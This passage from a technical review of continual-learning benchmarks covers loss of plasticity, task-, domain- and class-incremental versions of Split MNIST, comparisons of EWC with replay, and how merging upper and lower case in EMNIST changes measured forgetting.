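Width reduced forgetting only under the usual scaling, where widening a network also makes it lazier, meaning that its hidden units change less during training. Under the other scaling, width made little difference. This may explain the earlier disagreement, in which one group found that wide networks forget less and another found that the advantage disappears with longer training, which gives the hidden units more time to change.

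Some of the evidence on scrambled digits is very small in scale. Graldi and colleagues tested the effect of width on two tasks of 30 images each and measured the loss on the training images, because they wanted to compare it with a calculation for an infinitely wide network. The computation this requires rises steeply with the number of images. They found the same pattern with larger convolutional networks on Split CIFAR-10.

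For the partly scrambled digits, they used five tasks and a network 4,096 units wide. They measured forgetting as a share of peak accuracy, so a fall from 40 to 30 per cent (a quarter) counts as more forgetting than a fall from 100 to 80 per cent (a fifth). Forgetting stayed low as training became richer, up to a threshold, and then rose sharply. The threshold was higher when the tasks were more similar. On Split CIFAR-10 and fully scrambled MNIST, the best overall setting was about 0.1, close to the lazy end. The best setting moved toward 1 as the tasks became more alike, which fits the usual experience that rich training is best when the data do not change.

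### Hundreds of tasks and the loss of plasticity

A small network cannot remember an unlimited number of scrambles. *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks* (2025) trains networks with only 50 hidden units on 200 of them. The paper's method aims to remember only about the last five tasks. The paper also chooses the settings for a version of EWC by its accuracy on the first ten tasks. Those settings may not suit the other 190, because a penalty that builds up with each task can hold the weights too rigidly for the network to learn new ones.

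Networks can also become worse at learning without any penalty. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) uses the term loss of plasticity for a network's declining ability to learn from new data after long training. A network can lose plasticity without forgetting, or forget without losing plasticity. In the accuracy matrix, forgetting appears as a fall down a column, as accuracy on one task drops while the network learns others, whereas loss of plasticity appears as a fall along the diagonal, as the network does worse on each new task even just after training on it.

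Dohare and colleagues showed this with photographs. They built a long series of tasks from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Each task was to tell two classes apart. Networks got up to 88 per cent of the test images right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a linear classifier, or worse. In a second experiment, they added the classes of CIFAR-100 five at a time and kept training on all the old classes, so that forgetting could not explain a drop in accuracy. With all 100 classes added, the network was 5 per cent less accurate than one trained from scratch on the same images.

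In these networks many units had become almost permanently inactive, and the rest were less varied. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, resets a tiny fraction of the least-used units to random starting values at each step. Penalising large weights helped too. Dropout, which had reduced forgetting in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments, made the loss of plasticity worse.

Permuted MNIST suits this question because its tasks are equally hard for a fully connected network, so a falling score must come from the network. The usual measure is also different. Razavi Rohani, Khajavi and colleagues (2026), in *NeuMoSync*, use average online accuracy, which is the mean accuracy over all batches of a task during training. It rewards fast learning and does not count accuracy on old tasks. *Plasticity of Growing and Elastic Neural Networks in Online Continual Learning* (2026)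 applies the test to MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with 10,000 or 40,000 images per task.

Other versions change the labels but not the pixels. The table compares them by the smallest change a fully connected network would need to solve the next task.

| Test | What changes between tasks | Smallest sufficient change |
|---|---|---|
| Permuted pixels | the order of the pixels | reorder the first layer's weights |
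| Shuffled labels | which label each class has | reorder the output layer's weights |
| Random labels | every image gets its own random label | no such shortcut; the network must memorise again |

The tests therefore measure different abilities. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) explains that random labels leave nothing to generalise, so accuracy on the training images is the only meaningful score. Permuted pixels and shuffled labels allow a test on held-out images. *SingularClip* (2026) says that Permuted MNIST requires the network to relearn its whole internal representation, while random labels require it only to reorder its last layer. The claim about random labels is true for shuffled labels but not when each image gets its own random label, because two images that shared a label in one task may have different labels in the next. The claim about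 Permuted MNIST may describe what training does in practice, but the network could solve the task by changing only its first layer.

The choice of test strongly affects the result. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, trained a four-layer fully connected network on MNIST images with random labels. Its training accuracy fell from 100 per cent to chance after 50 tasks. On scrambled EMNIST characters, a four-layer network lost only about 10 per cent of its test accuracy over 100 tasks. Liu and Mou suggest that this network could reuse features it had already learned. The two experiments use different datasets and measure different kinds of accuracy, so they do not show exactly how much harder random labels are.

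Liu and Mou also question the sudden switch between tasks that all these tests share. They made the switch gradual, for instance by blending each image under the old pixel ordering with the same image under the new one and slowly raising the new one's share. For random labels, they faded each old label into an even spread over all classes and then into the new label. With abrupt changes, accuracy on the random-label task dropped markedly after 20 tasks, but it stayed nearly perfect when each change took 50 small steps. They conclude that the standard tests may overstate how much plasticity networks would lose in a world that changes gradually.

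How suddenly the data changes depends on where the network is used. A word's meaning may drift over years, but a robot moved to a new building sees no mixture of the two places, as Liu and Mou acknowledge. For sudden changes, they propose training on a mixture of old and new examples and gradually raising the share of new ones. This requires keeping some old data for a while, which many continual learning experiments forbid.

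## Tests that split the classes, and what the network is told at test time

Split tests change which classes appear and leave the pixels unchanged. Split MNIST presents the digits in five pairs, from 0 and 1 up to 8 and 9. Any dataset with ten numbered classes can be split the same way. On Fashion-MNIST, this pairs T-shirts with trousers, pullovers with dresses, coats with sandals, shirts with sneakers, and bags with ankle boots. On CIFAR-10, it pairs airplanes with automobiles, birds with cats, deer with dogs, frogs with horses, and ships with trucks. *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues, 2020) keeps the CIFAR-10 classes in the same order in every run. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) puts the digits into new random pairs for each run.

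### One sequence, three questions

After the last task, the experimenter tests the network on images from all five. Van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, distinguish three versions of this test by whether it supplies the task each image comes from and, if it doesn't, whether the network has to work the task out. Hsu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios*, arrived at the same three independently. For an image of a 1, the questions are:

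| Version | Does the test supply the pair? | Question | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | yes | Is it a 0 or a 1? | 50% |
| Domain-incremental | no | Is it the first or the second digit of its pair? | 50% |
| Class-incremental | no | Which of the ten digits is it? | 10% |

With the usual digit pairs, the domain-incremental question amounts to "even or odd?" A network that has learned to label 0 as "first" must later give 2 the same label, though the two digits look different. The supplement to *Three types of incremental learning* gives a more natural example, in which a network learns cats and chickens, then dogs and ducks. The task-incremental question is "cat or chicken?" or "dog or duck?", depending on the image. The domain-incremental question is "mammal or bird?", and the class-incremental question is which of the four animals the image shows.

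Let x be the image, c the pair of classes it belongs to, and y the position of its class in that pair. The network has to learn to predict y from x and c in the task-incremental version, y from x alone in the domain-incremental version, and both c and y from x in the class-incremental version.

Suppose a network with one output per digit has finished all five tasks, and an image of a 1 produces a score of 4 for "1", 6 for "7", 1 for "0" and 0 for each of the other seven digits. The network turns scores into probabilities by computing e^score for each digit and dividing by the total over the digits included. If only 0 and 1 are included, "1" gets 54.6 ÷ (54.6 + 2.7) = 0.95, and the answer is right. If all ten are included, the total is 467.7, so "7" gets 0.86 and "1" gets 0.12, and the answer is wrong. The weights and the image are the same in both cases. The domain-incremental version needs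 a different output layer, with one output for the first digit in each task's pair and one for the second. Mistaking a 1 for a 7 would not cause an error in that version, because both are odd and so come second in their pairs, but mistaking it for a 4 would.

Having fewer classes to choose from helps even a network that has forgotten nothing. Buzzega and colleagues trained a ResNet18 jointly on all of CIFAR-10. It scored 92.2 per cent when choosing among all ten classes and 98.3 per cent when told which pair of classes contained the answer. After plain sequential training, the scores were 19.6 and about 61 per cent.

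Many papers name the versions after the output layer, calling the task-incremental test "multi-headed" and the class-incremental one "single-headed". Van de Ven and Tolias avoid these names because a network can also use the task's identity in its hidden layers, for example by switching on different units for each task, and because "single-headed" fits both the domain-incremental and the class-incremental versions. The labels task-, domain- and class-incremental describe only the test. In all three versions, most experimenters tell the program during training when one task ends and the next begins.

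### Why the newest digits win

In the class-incremental version of Split MNIST, plain sequential training ends with an accuracy very close to 20 per cent. A network gets that score if it classifies the last pair of digits almost perfectly and every older digit wrongly, since the average over the five pairs is then (0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 99.5) ÷ 5 = 19.9. In *Continual Learning through Control Minimization*, De Haan, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues (2026) plotted which class their networks chose for each test image. With online EWC, a variant of EWC that keeps one running penalty for all old tasks, nearly all the predictions were classes from the latest task.

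The cause is the slope of the loss at each output, p(k) − y(k). It makes every training step on a 9 raise the score for "9" and lower the other nine scores. Only 8s and 9s appear in the last task of Split MNIST, so every step lowers the scores of the eight older classes. Mixing some stored images into training still leaves a bias, which *SS-IL* (2020) attributes to the same imbalance, because the new images far outnumber the stored ones.

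A step on a 9 also changes the scores that a 1 would get. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, derive the slope for the weights that feed output k, which is [p(k) − y(k)] × h, where h is the list of activations in the last hidden layer. After a step of size η on a 9, the score for "1" on an image of a 1 changes by

−η × p(1) × (h₉ · h₁)

and its score for "9" rises by η × [1 − p(9)] × (h₉ · h₁). Here h₉ and h₁ are the activations that the two images produce, and the dot means multiplying them unit by unit and adding up. With rectified linear units no activation is negative, so the sum cannot be negative either. As far as the output layer goes, then, every 9 makes the network more likely to call a 1 a 9, and the effect is largest when the two digits activate the same units. The hidden layers change as well, which this calculation leaves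 out.

A penalty on weight changes, such as EWC's, does little against this. De Haan and colleagues point out that the penalty depends only on the current weights, so it adds the same correction whatever image is in the batch. The push against the old outputs varies from image to image, so the penalty can offset the average push but not each one. They tested this on two tasks of Split MNIST with a network small enough to compute how the weights matter in combination, which EWC normally ignores. Even with this better estimate, the loss over all the classes fell at first and then rose again. EWC's failure in this version therefore doesn't seem to come from a poor measure of importance.

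Several remedies change how the output layer is trained. *Natural Gradient Descent for Online Continual Learning* (2026) describes the "labels trick", which includes only the classes in the current batch in the training loss, so that training on 8s and 9s no longer lowers the outputs for earlier digits. *Incremental Learning with Repetition via Pseudo-Feature Projection* (2025) reports that freezing the output weights of absent classes removes much of the bias toward recent ones. In *A Closer Look at Rehearsal-Free Continual Learning* (2022), the network makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each class instead of dividing a total probability of 1 among them. This makes EWC competitive with other methods that store no images, even when the network isn't told the task at test time.

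These remedies keep the old scores from falling, but they leave a second difficulty, which van de Ven and colleagues hypothesise is why regularisation fails here. A penalty can preserve what the network learned about telling 0 from 1 while it learns to tell 2 from 3, but no training step compares a 1 with a 2, so nothing puts their scores on a common scale. Replay makes that comparison during training.

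De Haan and colleagues' own results fit this account. Their method stores no images and protects old knowledge by adjusting the activity of the units while the network processes each image. It reached 51.4 per cent on class-incremental Split MNIST, compared with 19.8 for EWC, and it mistook old digits for new ones as well as new for old. The old outputs had apparently stopped collapsing, but the network still couldn't compare digits from different tasks well. Replay with only 200 stored images reached 71.1 per cent.

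### Three comparisons on Split MNIST

Van de Ven and Tolias, van de Ven and colleagues, and Hsu and colleagues all used a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 400 units and batches of 128 images. In the task-incremental version they gave each pair its own output head. Van de Ven and Tolias trained on 2,000 batches per task and averaged 20 runs. Van de Ven and colleagues kept those settings, added methods, and let the replay methods store 100 images per digit. Their average accuracies, in per cent, were:

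| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 84.3 | 60.1 | 19.9 |
| EWC | 99.1 | 63.0 | 20.6 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 99.2 | 66.9 | 21.2 |
| Learning without forgetting | 99.6 | 71.2 | 21.9 |
| Replay of stored images | 99.0 | 93.8 | 88.8 |
| Replay of generated images | 99.5 | 95.6 | 90.4 |
| Generative classifier | – | – | 93.8 |
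| Separate network per task | 99.6 | – | – |
| Joint training | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 |

Synaptic intelligence, from Zenke and colleagues, is a method related to EWC. Learning without forgetting penalises the network when its answers on the new images differ from those of a saved copy of the old network. The generative classifier learns a separate model of what each digit looks like and picks the digit whose model fits an image best. It never needs to see two digits together in training, because it compares them at test time. The methods that generate images or model each class separately used up to three times as many weights as the others.

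In the task-incremental column, every method scores within a point of joint training. EWC scores three points above plain training in the domain-incremental version and about the same as plain training in the class-incremental one. Van de Ven and Tolias found the same pattern three years earlier, with EWC at 98.6 per cent in the task-incremental version, 64.0 in the domain-incremental and 20.0 in the class-incremental. The scores of methods that appear in both studies differ by no more than three points.

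They also ran ten tasks of Permuted MNIST in all three versions. In the class-incremental version, the network must identify both the digit and the pixel ordering, which makes 100 possible answers. EWC scored 94.7 per cent when the network was told the ordering, 94.3 when it was neither told the ordering nor required to identify it, and 25.0 when it had to identify it. EWC's good reputation on Permuted MNIST therefore depends on tests that don't require the network to identify the ordering. Learning without forgetting did worse than plain training in the first two versions, presumably because images in a new pixel ordering give no information about how the network responded to images in the old ones.

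Hsu and colleagues tested how well simple methods do with proper tuning and equal memory, training for four passes over each task and averaging ten runs. EWC and its relatives store extra numbers for every weight, about 1.14 million in all for this network. The same memory holds about 1,100 digit images, or 4,400 if each pixel takes one byte instead of four.

| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
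|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training, Adam optimiser | 93.5 | 55.2 | 19.7 |
| Plain training, Adagrad optimiser | 98.1 | 58.1 | 19.8 |
| Equal penalty on every weight | 98.2 | 66.0 | 22.5 |
| EWC | 97.7 | 58.9 | 19.8 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 98.6 | 64.8 | 19.7 |
| GEM | 98.4 | 96.2 | 92.2 |
| Replay, 1,100 stored images | 99.4 | 95.2 | 90.8 |
| Replay, 4,400 stored images | 99.6 | 97.1 | 95.6 |
| Joint training | 99.5 | 98.6 | 97.5 |

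With the same memory, replay scored 91 per cent on the class-incremental test and EWC scored 20 per cent. Saving memory is therefore no reason to prefer EWC on digits, although a rule against keeping old data might be. A penalty that treats every weight as equally important did at least as well as EWC in all three versions. Plain training with a different optimiser (the rule that turns slopes into weight changes) also did at least as well as EWC in the task-incremental version.

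Earlier papers had disagreed about whether EWC works even on task-incremental Split MNIST. Van de Ven and Tolias got it to work by trying penalty strengths (λ) several orders of magnitude above the usual ones. Such large values help because telling two digits apart is so easy that the network ends each task almost certain of its answers, which makes the squared gradients EWC uses to compute importance nearly vanish. When the network gives the right digit a probability of 0.9, the squared gradient includes a factor of (0.1)², or one hundredth, and at 0.999 that factor falls to one millionth. Liu and Chang consider this a basic flaw in EWC and propose reversing the signs of the output scores before computing importance.

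Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared five ways of computing importance on the same test. With the best λ for each, all five reached between 98.9 and 99.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 85.4 for plain training, though the best λ differed by orders of magnitude. He suspects the test is too easy to show differences between the methods. On task-incremental Split CIFAR-10, they ranged from 83.3 to 84.9 per cent, compared with 69.5 for plain training, and exact computation did best.

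The ranking does not depend on sharp boundaries between tasks. The supplement to *Three types of incremental learning* describes a stream of 10,000 batches in which each pair of digits fades in, appears alone for a while and fades out, with the first pair returning at the end. Plain training did better than with sharp boundaries, reaching 97.2, 74.8 and 43.1 per cent in the task-, domain- and class-incremental versions. The last figure corresponds to about two pairs out of five, as expected when the stream ends on the first pair shortly after the fifth. In the class-incremental version, synaptic intelligence still gained nothing (42.7 per cent), while replay with 1,000 stored images reached 93.9 per cent.

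### Farquhar and Gal's five conditions

Farquhar and Gal approached the same problem through applications. Their examples include a Mars rover that must adapt to loose soil without forgetting how to drive on rock, and a hospital that is not allowed to pass its patients' data on to the next hospital. From such cases they draw five conditions for a test of continual learning, each of which some common kind of experiment omits.

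| Condition | Experiment that leaves it out |
|---|---|
| Later images resemble earlier ones enough to cause some confident wrong answers | Permuted MNIST |
| All tasks share one output head | Split MNIST with a head for each pair |
| The test does not supply the task | Split MNIST with the other eight outputs blocked at test time |
| The network cannot retrain freely on old tasks | Several rounds through the whole sequence |
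| There are more than two tasks | Training on one dataset, then on another |

They accept that some applications do not need all five conditions, but ask researchers to say when they drop one. They recommend Split MNIST with a single shared head as a first test because it meets all five.

Farquhar and Gal compare methods that carry old knowledge forward only in the weights with one that also generates images of old digits. EWC and variational continual learning (VCL) are the weight-only methods. VCL keeps a probability distribution for each weight and starts each task from the distribution it had at the end of the previous one. Variational generative replay (VGR) trains an image generator on each digit and mixes 6,000 generated images per digit into later training. Farquhar and Gal also run VCL with 40 stored images per task, on which the network trains briefly before each test, and a control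 that uses those stored images but starts each task without the old distribution.

With one shared head, EWC and VCL classified only the most recent pair correctly. VCL with stored images did better, but the control showed the gain came entirely from the images. VGR averaged 96 per cent. With a separate head for each pair, all the methods did similarly well.

The most informative experiment trained the networks with a shared head, as before, and blocked the outputs for the other eight digits only at test time. All the methods succeeded again, so the networks that had failed the ten-way test could still tell a 0 from a 1. Much of the forgetting measured in the class-incremental version is a failure to compare old digits with new ones, and at most part of it is lost knowledge of the old digits themselves.

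Scores were lower on Fashion-MNIST, even with larger networks, but the methods ranked in the same order. With a shared head, VCL fell further behind VGR, while tests with separate heads and blocked outputs again showed no clear difference between the methods. The usual class pairs may partly explain this, since they put pullovers, coats and shirts in different tasks, and a network with separate heads never has to tell them apart.

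The remaining conditions made less difference to the ranking. EWC and VCL still did badly with a shared head when Farquhar and Gal went through all five tasks five times. The number of tasks did matter for one comparison. VCL with stored images was about as good as VGR after two tasks, and the gap opened only later.

Their choice of λ = 10 can't explain why EWC failed. Van de Ven and Tolias later needed far larger values on these easy pairs, but they searched a wide range and still got 20 per cent on the class-incremental test.

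The success of generative replay calls for more caution. VGR took about 52 minutes to train, including the generators, while VCL with stored images took seven. A shortened version of VGR took ten minutes and reached 90 per cent. Digits are also easy to generate. When van de Ven and colleagues ran generative replay on class-incremental Split CIFAR-100, it scored 9.7 per cent, barely above plain training at 7.7, while replay of stored images reached 37.6.

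Researchers still use the shared-head test, often with some replay built in. *On the Stability of Growth in Structural Plasticity* (2026) runs Split MNIST and Split Fashion-MNIST with a single ten-way head, and in most of its runs half of each later batch comes from a store of at most 200 old images. Without these images, forgetting would obscure the effect of adding and removing units during training, which the paper studies.

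### When the task is known

Farquhar and Gal object to telling the network which task each test image comes from, because with that information one could train a separate classifier for each task and avoid forgetting altogether. Van de Ven and colleagues agree that separate classifiers are the right comparison, but they defend this task-incremental version of the test. Someone who learns several sports or musical instruments always knows which one they are playing. In such cases the aim is to use what the network learns on one task to help with the others, so that it learns them better than separate networks would, or with fewer weights.

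They therefore propose a stricter lower bound, in which each task gets its own network and all the networks together have no more weights than the shared one. On Split MNIST these separate networks scored 99.57 per cent, better than EWC (99.06), synaptic intelligence (99.20) and replay of stored images (98.98), and about the same as learning without forgetting (99.60). Most of the methods that look successful next to plain training, which scored 84 per cent, therefore did worse than separate networks. The comparison depends on the size of the networks and the amount of data. In Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's rotated-digit experiment, tiny separate networks did far worse than GEM.

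The supplement to *Three types of incremental learning* explains that adding a detector to identify the task and pick the right head doesn't turn the class-incremental problem into the easier one. The detector has to tell the pair 0 and 1 from the pair 6 and 7, and it is also trained on the pairs one at a time, so learning to identify the task is itself a class-incremental problem.

Telling the network which task it faces also fits poorly with the theory behind VCL. In that theory, a single distribution over the weights summarizes all the data so far and should match the one the network would have learned from all the data at once. *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning* points out that predictions from this distribution need no task identifier. VCL's good scores with separate heads are therefore weak evidence for the theory.

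Some researchers choose the task-incremental version because their method does badly in the others. *Fishers for Free?* (2025), which tests a less compute-intensive way to calculate EWC's importance values, gives this reason. The choice is reasonable for comparing two variants of EWC if the test leaves room for them to differ, but it often leaves very little. De Haan and colleagues ran task-incremental Split CIFAR-10 on top of a ResNet18 that they had pretrained and then frozen. Plain sequential training, which has no protection against forgetting, scored 95.5 per cent, the same as EWC. Joint training scored 98.3 and synaptic intelligence 92.6.

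## Merging upper and lower case letters in EMNIST

In a class-incremental test, the network must choose among all the classes it has seen so far, so the images must contain enough information to make that choice. Digits and CIFAR-10 photographs nearly always do, but handwritten letters often don't, because many lowercase letters differ from their capitals mainly in size, and EMNIST's preprocessing removes most size differences. If C and c have separate labels and arrive at different times, the network must either lose accuracy on C or fail to learn c, however well it retains earlier classes.

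### Six versions of one collection

Cohen and colleagues drew all six versions of EMNIST from the same NIST collection, which holds characters from more than 500 writers.

| Version | Classes | Training / test images | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByClass | 62 | 697,932 / 116,323 | digits, capitals and small letters all separate |
| ByMerge | 47 | 697,932 / 116,323 | 15 letters have one label for both cases |
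| Balanced | 47 | 112,800 / 18,800 | as ByMerge, with equal numbers per class |
| Letters | 26 | 124,800 / 20,800 | one label per letter, no digits |
| Digits | 10 | 240,000 / 40,000 | digits only |
| MNIST | 10 | 60,000 / 10,000 | digits only, same size as the original MNIST |

ByClass and ByMerge contain the same 814,255 images with different labels. ByMerge combines the upper and lower case classes of 15 letters whose two forms look similar, including C, K and M, as NIST had suggested for the original collection. The other eleven letters (A, B, D, E, F, G, H, N, Q, R and T) keep a class for each case. Cohen and colleagues meant Balanced to be the most widely useful version, and gave it 47 classes instead of 62 to avoid errors that come purely from confusing upper and lower case.

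Researchers can also regroup the labels. *Entropic Associative Memory for Manuscript Symbols* (2022) uses the 47 classes and then a set of 36 that keeps the digits and merges the upper and lower case of every letter.

A table in Cohen and colleagues' paper lists the Letters version with 37 classes, 88,800 training images and 14,800 test images. These numbers match the 37 letter classes in Balanced, which have 2,400 training and 400 test images each, so the row probably describes the wrong set. NIST's dataset page lists Letters with 26 balanced classes and 145,600 characters. This matches the files Cohen and colleagues released, which have 4,800 training and 800 test images per letter.

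### Why C and c look alike

The original NIST images are black-and-white scans of 128 by 128 pixels. To convert one, Cohen and colleagues blur it slightly, crop it to the smallest rectangle that contains the character, and centre that rectangle in a square as wide as its longer side. They add an empty border of two pixels and shrink or enlarge the result to 28 by 28. A capital C 60 pixels high and a small c 30 pixels high both end up filling nearly the whole frame. Cropping also removes the character's position on the line, which would help distinguish a p, whose tail hangs below the line, from a P.

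Cohen and colleagues found that networks of every size they tried classified digits better when the digits filled the frame than in the original MNIST. They think this is because fewer pixels are blank, which leaves more room for detail. Digits have no upper and lower case, so filling the frame doesn't make them harder to tell apart.

Some trace of a letter's size may survive rescaling, because a small c written with the same pen as a capital C has thicker strokes for its height, and enlarging it makes them look thicker still. Cohen and colleagues looked at some of the original forms and attributed the confusion between cases to inconsistent handwriting rather than wrong labels. They also noted that relative size varies between writers, so keeping the original sizes would not have settled every case.

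### Accuracy before and after merging

Cohen and colleagues tested the versions with two simple classifiers, a linear one and a network with a hidden layer of up to 10,000 units. The hidden layer's incoming weights are random and fixed. The researchers calculated only the output weights, using an exact formula instead of many small training steps. The table gives the test accuracies in per cent with the largest hidden layer.

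| Labels | Classes | Linear classifier | With hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByClass | 62 | 51.80 | 77.57 |
| ByMerge | 47 | 50.51 | 80.87 |
| Balanced | 47 | 50.93 | 78.02 |
| Letters taken from ByMerge | 37 | not reported | 75.0 |
| Letters | 26 | 55.78 | 85.15 |

The hidden-layer scores for ByClass and ByMerge come from the text of the paper. Its summary table gives scores about eight points lower, 69.71 for ByClass and 72.57 for ByMerge. The paper's latest version still contains both pairs, and the NIST page lists no accuracies to check them against. The two pairs may come from different runs, because the spread between trials is also much larger in the table (1.18 points for ByMerge, against 0.05 in the text). Merging raises accuracy by 3.3 points in the text and 2.9 in the table, so the size of the gain is fairly reliable, but neither pair of absolute scores is a safe baseline for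 later work.

The gain on letters must be larger than three points, because about half of the images are digits, whose labels don't change. If accuracy on digits stayed the same, accuracy on letters rose by about 6.5 points.

Merging helps a stronger classifier more. Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012), in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, tested groups of convolutional networks on the NIST letters with all 52 classes and with the 37 left after merging. Merging cut the error almost threefold, to 7.99 per cent, so most of these networks' mistakes on the 52 classes come from confusing upper and lower case.

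If the test had equal numbers of every class and the two forms of each of the 15 merged letters were identical, the best possible classifier would get all of the other 22 classes right and half of the examples in the 30 ambiguous ones. Its error would be 15 out of 52, or 28.8 per cent. Cireşan and colleagues had an error below 24 per cent on 52 classes, so their networks either found some real differences between the two forms or gained by guessing the more common one, since the collection has unequal class sizes.

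The linear classifier's accuracy fell slightly after merging, from 51.80 to 50.51 per cent. Merging the labels cannot by itself make a classifier worse. If the 62-class classifier were kept and each answer of "c" were read as "C", every right answer would stay right and some wrong ones would become right. But Cohen and colleagues calculated new weights for the merged labels. A linear classifier has one set of weights per class, which works like a single template, so after merging one template has to fit both K and k, or both M and m, instead of each letter form having its own. This probably explains the drop, though the uneven class sizes may contribute.

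A hidden layer removes most of the difficulty of learning two shapes per class, because some units can respond to one form and some to the other, and all of them can feed the same output. The Letters version depends on the hidden layer much more than ByMerge does, since it also joins pairs that look quite different, such as G and g, or A and a. Even so, the network with 10,000 hidden units scored 85.15 per cent on Letters and only 75.0 on the 37 letter classes taken from ByMerge, with the same number of training and test images. Removing case errors evidently raised accuracy more than learning two shapes per class lowered it.

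The score on the 37 classes also varied by about a point between trials, compared with 0.12 points for Letters. Cohen and colleagues attribute both the low score and the variation mainly to confusion between the upper and lower case forms of the same letter. That set already merged the 15 most similar pairs, so these errors must come from the eleven letters whose two forms NIST had considered distinct. ByMerge and Balanced therefore still contain some ambiguity between upper and lower case.

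Other look-alikes remain in every version that contains letters. In ByMerge, the main ones are the digit 1, the small l and the small i. In Letters, which has no digits, Cohen and colleagues' network confused I and L most, followed by G and Q, whose small forms are similar. It got only 65.5 per cent of Gs right, compared with 95.8 per cent of Os. *A Sobel-Gradient MLP Baseline for Handwritten Character Recognition* (2025), which tests a fully connected network on the edges in each image, found the same pairs. The network labelled 187 Is as L and 221 Ls as I, or 23 and 28 per cent of the 800 test images for each letter. It labelled 125 Gs as Q and 51 Qs as G.

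### When ambiguity counts as forgetting

The effect on measured forgetting (a task's best earlier accuracy minus its final accuracy) is inferred here from the formula and apparently has not been published. Suppose C comes in an early task and c in a later one, with separate labels, equal numbers of test images, and nothing in the images to tell them apart. After the early task, the network can label every C correctly because it has not yet learned that "c" is a possible answer.

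Once the network has learned both, it sees a set of identical-looking images of which half are C. Let s be the share that it labels "C". Then

accuracy on C = s

accuracy on c = 1 − s

measured forgetting on C = 1 − s

A network that has forgotten nothing but guesses evenly between upper and lower case has s = 0.5. Its accuracy on C has fallen from 100 to 50 per cent, so the formula gives 50 points of forgetting.

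The mean accuracy on the two classes is 50 per cent for any s, but the forgetting score can be anything from 0 to 100 points. Plain sequential training on c pushes s toward 0, which gives 100 points. A penalty so strong that the network never learns to answer "c" keeps s at 1, which gives none. Replay with equal numbers of each letter falls in between, because the loss

−½ ln p − ½ ln(1 − p)

where p is the probability of "C", is lowest at p = ½. On such a pair, replay therefore looks worse at preventing forgetting than a method that refused to learn the new letter.

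The effect is large enough to matter over a whole alphabet. Each design in the table has two tasks. The last column assumes a network that learns and remembers everything perfectly and guesses evenly between identical images. The calculation treats the two letters in each of the 15 merged pairs as identical and ignores all other look-alikes.

| Design | First task | Second task | Measured forgetting |
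|---|---|---|---|
| A label for each case | 26 capitals | 26 small letters as new classes | 28.8 points |
| One label per letter, both cases together | A to M in both cases | N to Z in both cases | 0 |
| One label per letter, cases in turn | 26 capitals | 26 small letters under the same labels | 0 |

In the first design, accuracy on the capitals falls 28.8 points, from 100 per cent to (11 + 7.5) ÷ 26 = 71.2 per cent. Joint training would also reach 71.2 per cent, so comparing the final accuracy with joint training shows that nothing was lost, while the forgetting score alone does not. The drop would probably be smaller with real letters, because stroke thickness and writing style separate some of the pairs.

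Merging the labels, as the Letters split does, removes the conflict because both forms of a letter appear in the same task with the same label. It also makes each task harder to learn, since a class such as G now has two shapes. This lowers accuracy just after learning, so it does not look like forgetting.

The third design, with capitals first and small letters later under the same labels, is a domain-incremental test. Training on c is also practice on C, which helps the network retain the 15 look-alike capitals. For the other eleven letters, the network has to learn the small letter's different shape while still recognising the capital. Losing the capital is real forgetting, because a network can learn both shapes. An average over the whole alphabet would understate this loss, since a network that lost all eleven distinct capitals and kept the rest would show a drop of only 42 points.

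The third design also keeps one conflict between different letters. The network first learns an upright stroke as capital I and is then trained on nearly the same stroke, lowercase l, labelled L. A test of this kind should therefore report results for I and L separately or leave them out.

Easily confused letters such as I and L also matter in a class-incremental test on the merged Letters version if they fall in different tasks. With tasks in alphabetical order, the network would learn I before L. The Sobel-gradient network misclassified 23 per cent of Is as Ls, even though it was trained on all the letters together. A class-incremental network that ended up equally good at telling them apart could lose about 23 percentage points of accuracy on I after learning L, and the forgetting formula would count the whole loss as forgetting.

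The Balanced split keeps the digits, which adds more pairs of similar-looking characters. *Adiabatic replay for continual learning* (2023) uses this split to simulate a learner with a lot of prior knowledge, with 20 classes in the first task and one class in each of the next five. If the classes follow the dataset's numbering, the first 20 are the digits and A to J, and the next five are K to O. The model would then learn L after 1 and I, and O after 0.

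The ambiguity between C and c doesn't matter in a task-incremental test that puts them in different tasks, because the network is given the task label and never has to choose between them. If they are in the same task, the ambiguity limits accuracy from the start but doesn't add to the forgetting score. The same pair of letters can therefore produce a large forgetting score or none, depending on how the experimenter groups the classes.

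### Separating confusion from lost knowledge

Accuracy on old classes falls as the list of possible answers grows, and identical classes are the extreme case of this problem. *Class-Incremental Learning*, the survey of methods, argues that this effect "will incorrectly contribute to the forgetting measure" and uses average accuracy as its main score instead. But identical classes also limit average accuracy, which could reach at most 71.2 per cent on the 52 separate letter classes in the example.

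Soutif-Cormerais, Masana and colleagues (2021), in *On the importance of cross-task features for class-incremental learning*, propose a measure called cumulative forgetting. For each k, they test the network on all the classes of tasks 1 to k and allow only those classes as answers. The forgetting for k is the network's best accuracy on that test so far minus its current accuracy. The set of allowed answers for a given k never grows, so a fall in accuracy can't come from having more answers to choose from.

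In the example with C and c, "c" is not an available answer in the test for the first task, so accuracy on C stays at 100 per cent and forgetting is zero. Accuracy on the test that covers both tasks is 50 per cent, but the network never scored higher on it, so this does not count as forgetting either. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues applied their measure to replay methods and concluded that forgetting was not the main cause of low class-incremental accuracy. Much of the shortfall came from features that failed to separate classes the network had not learned together.

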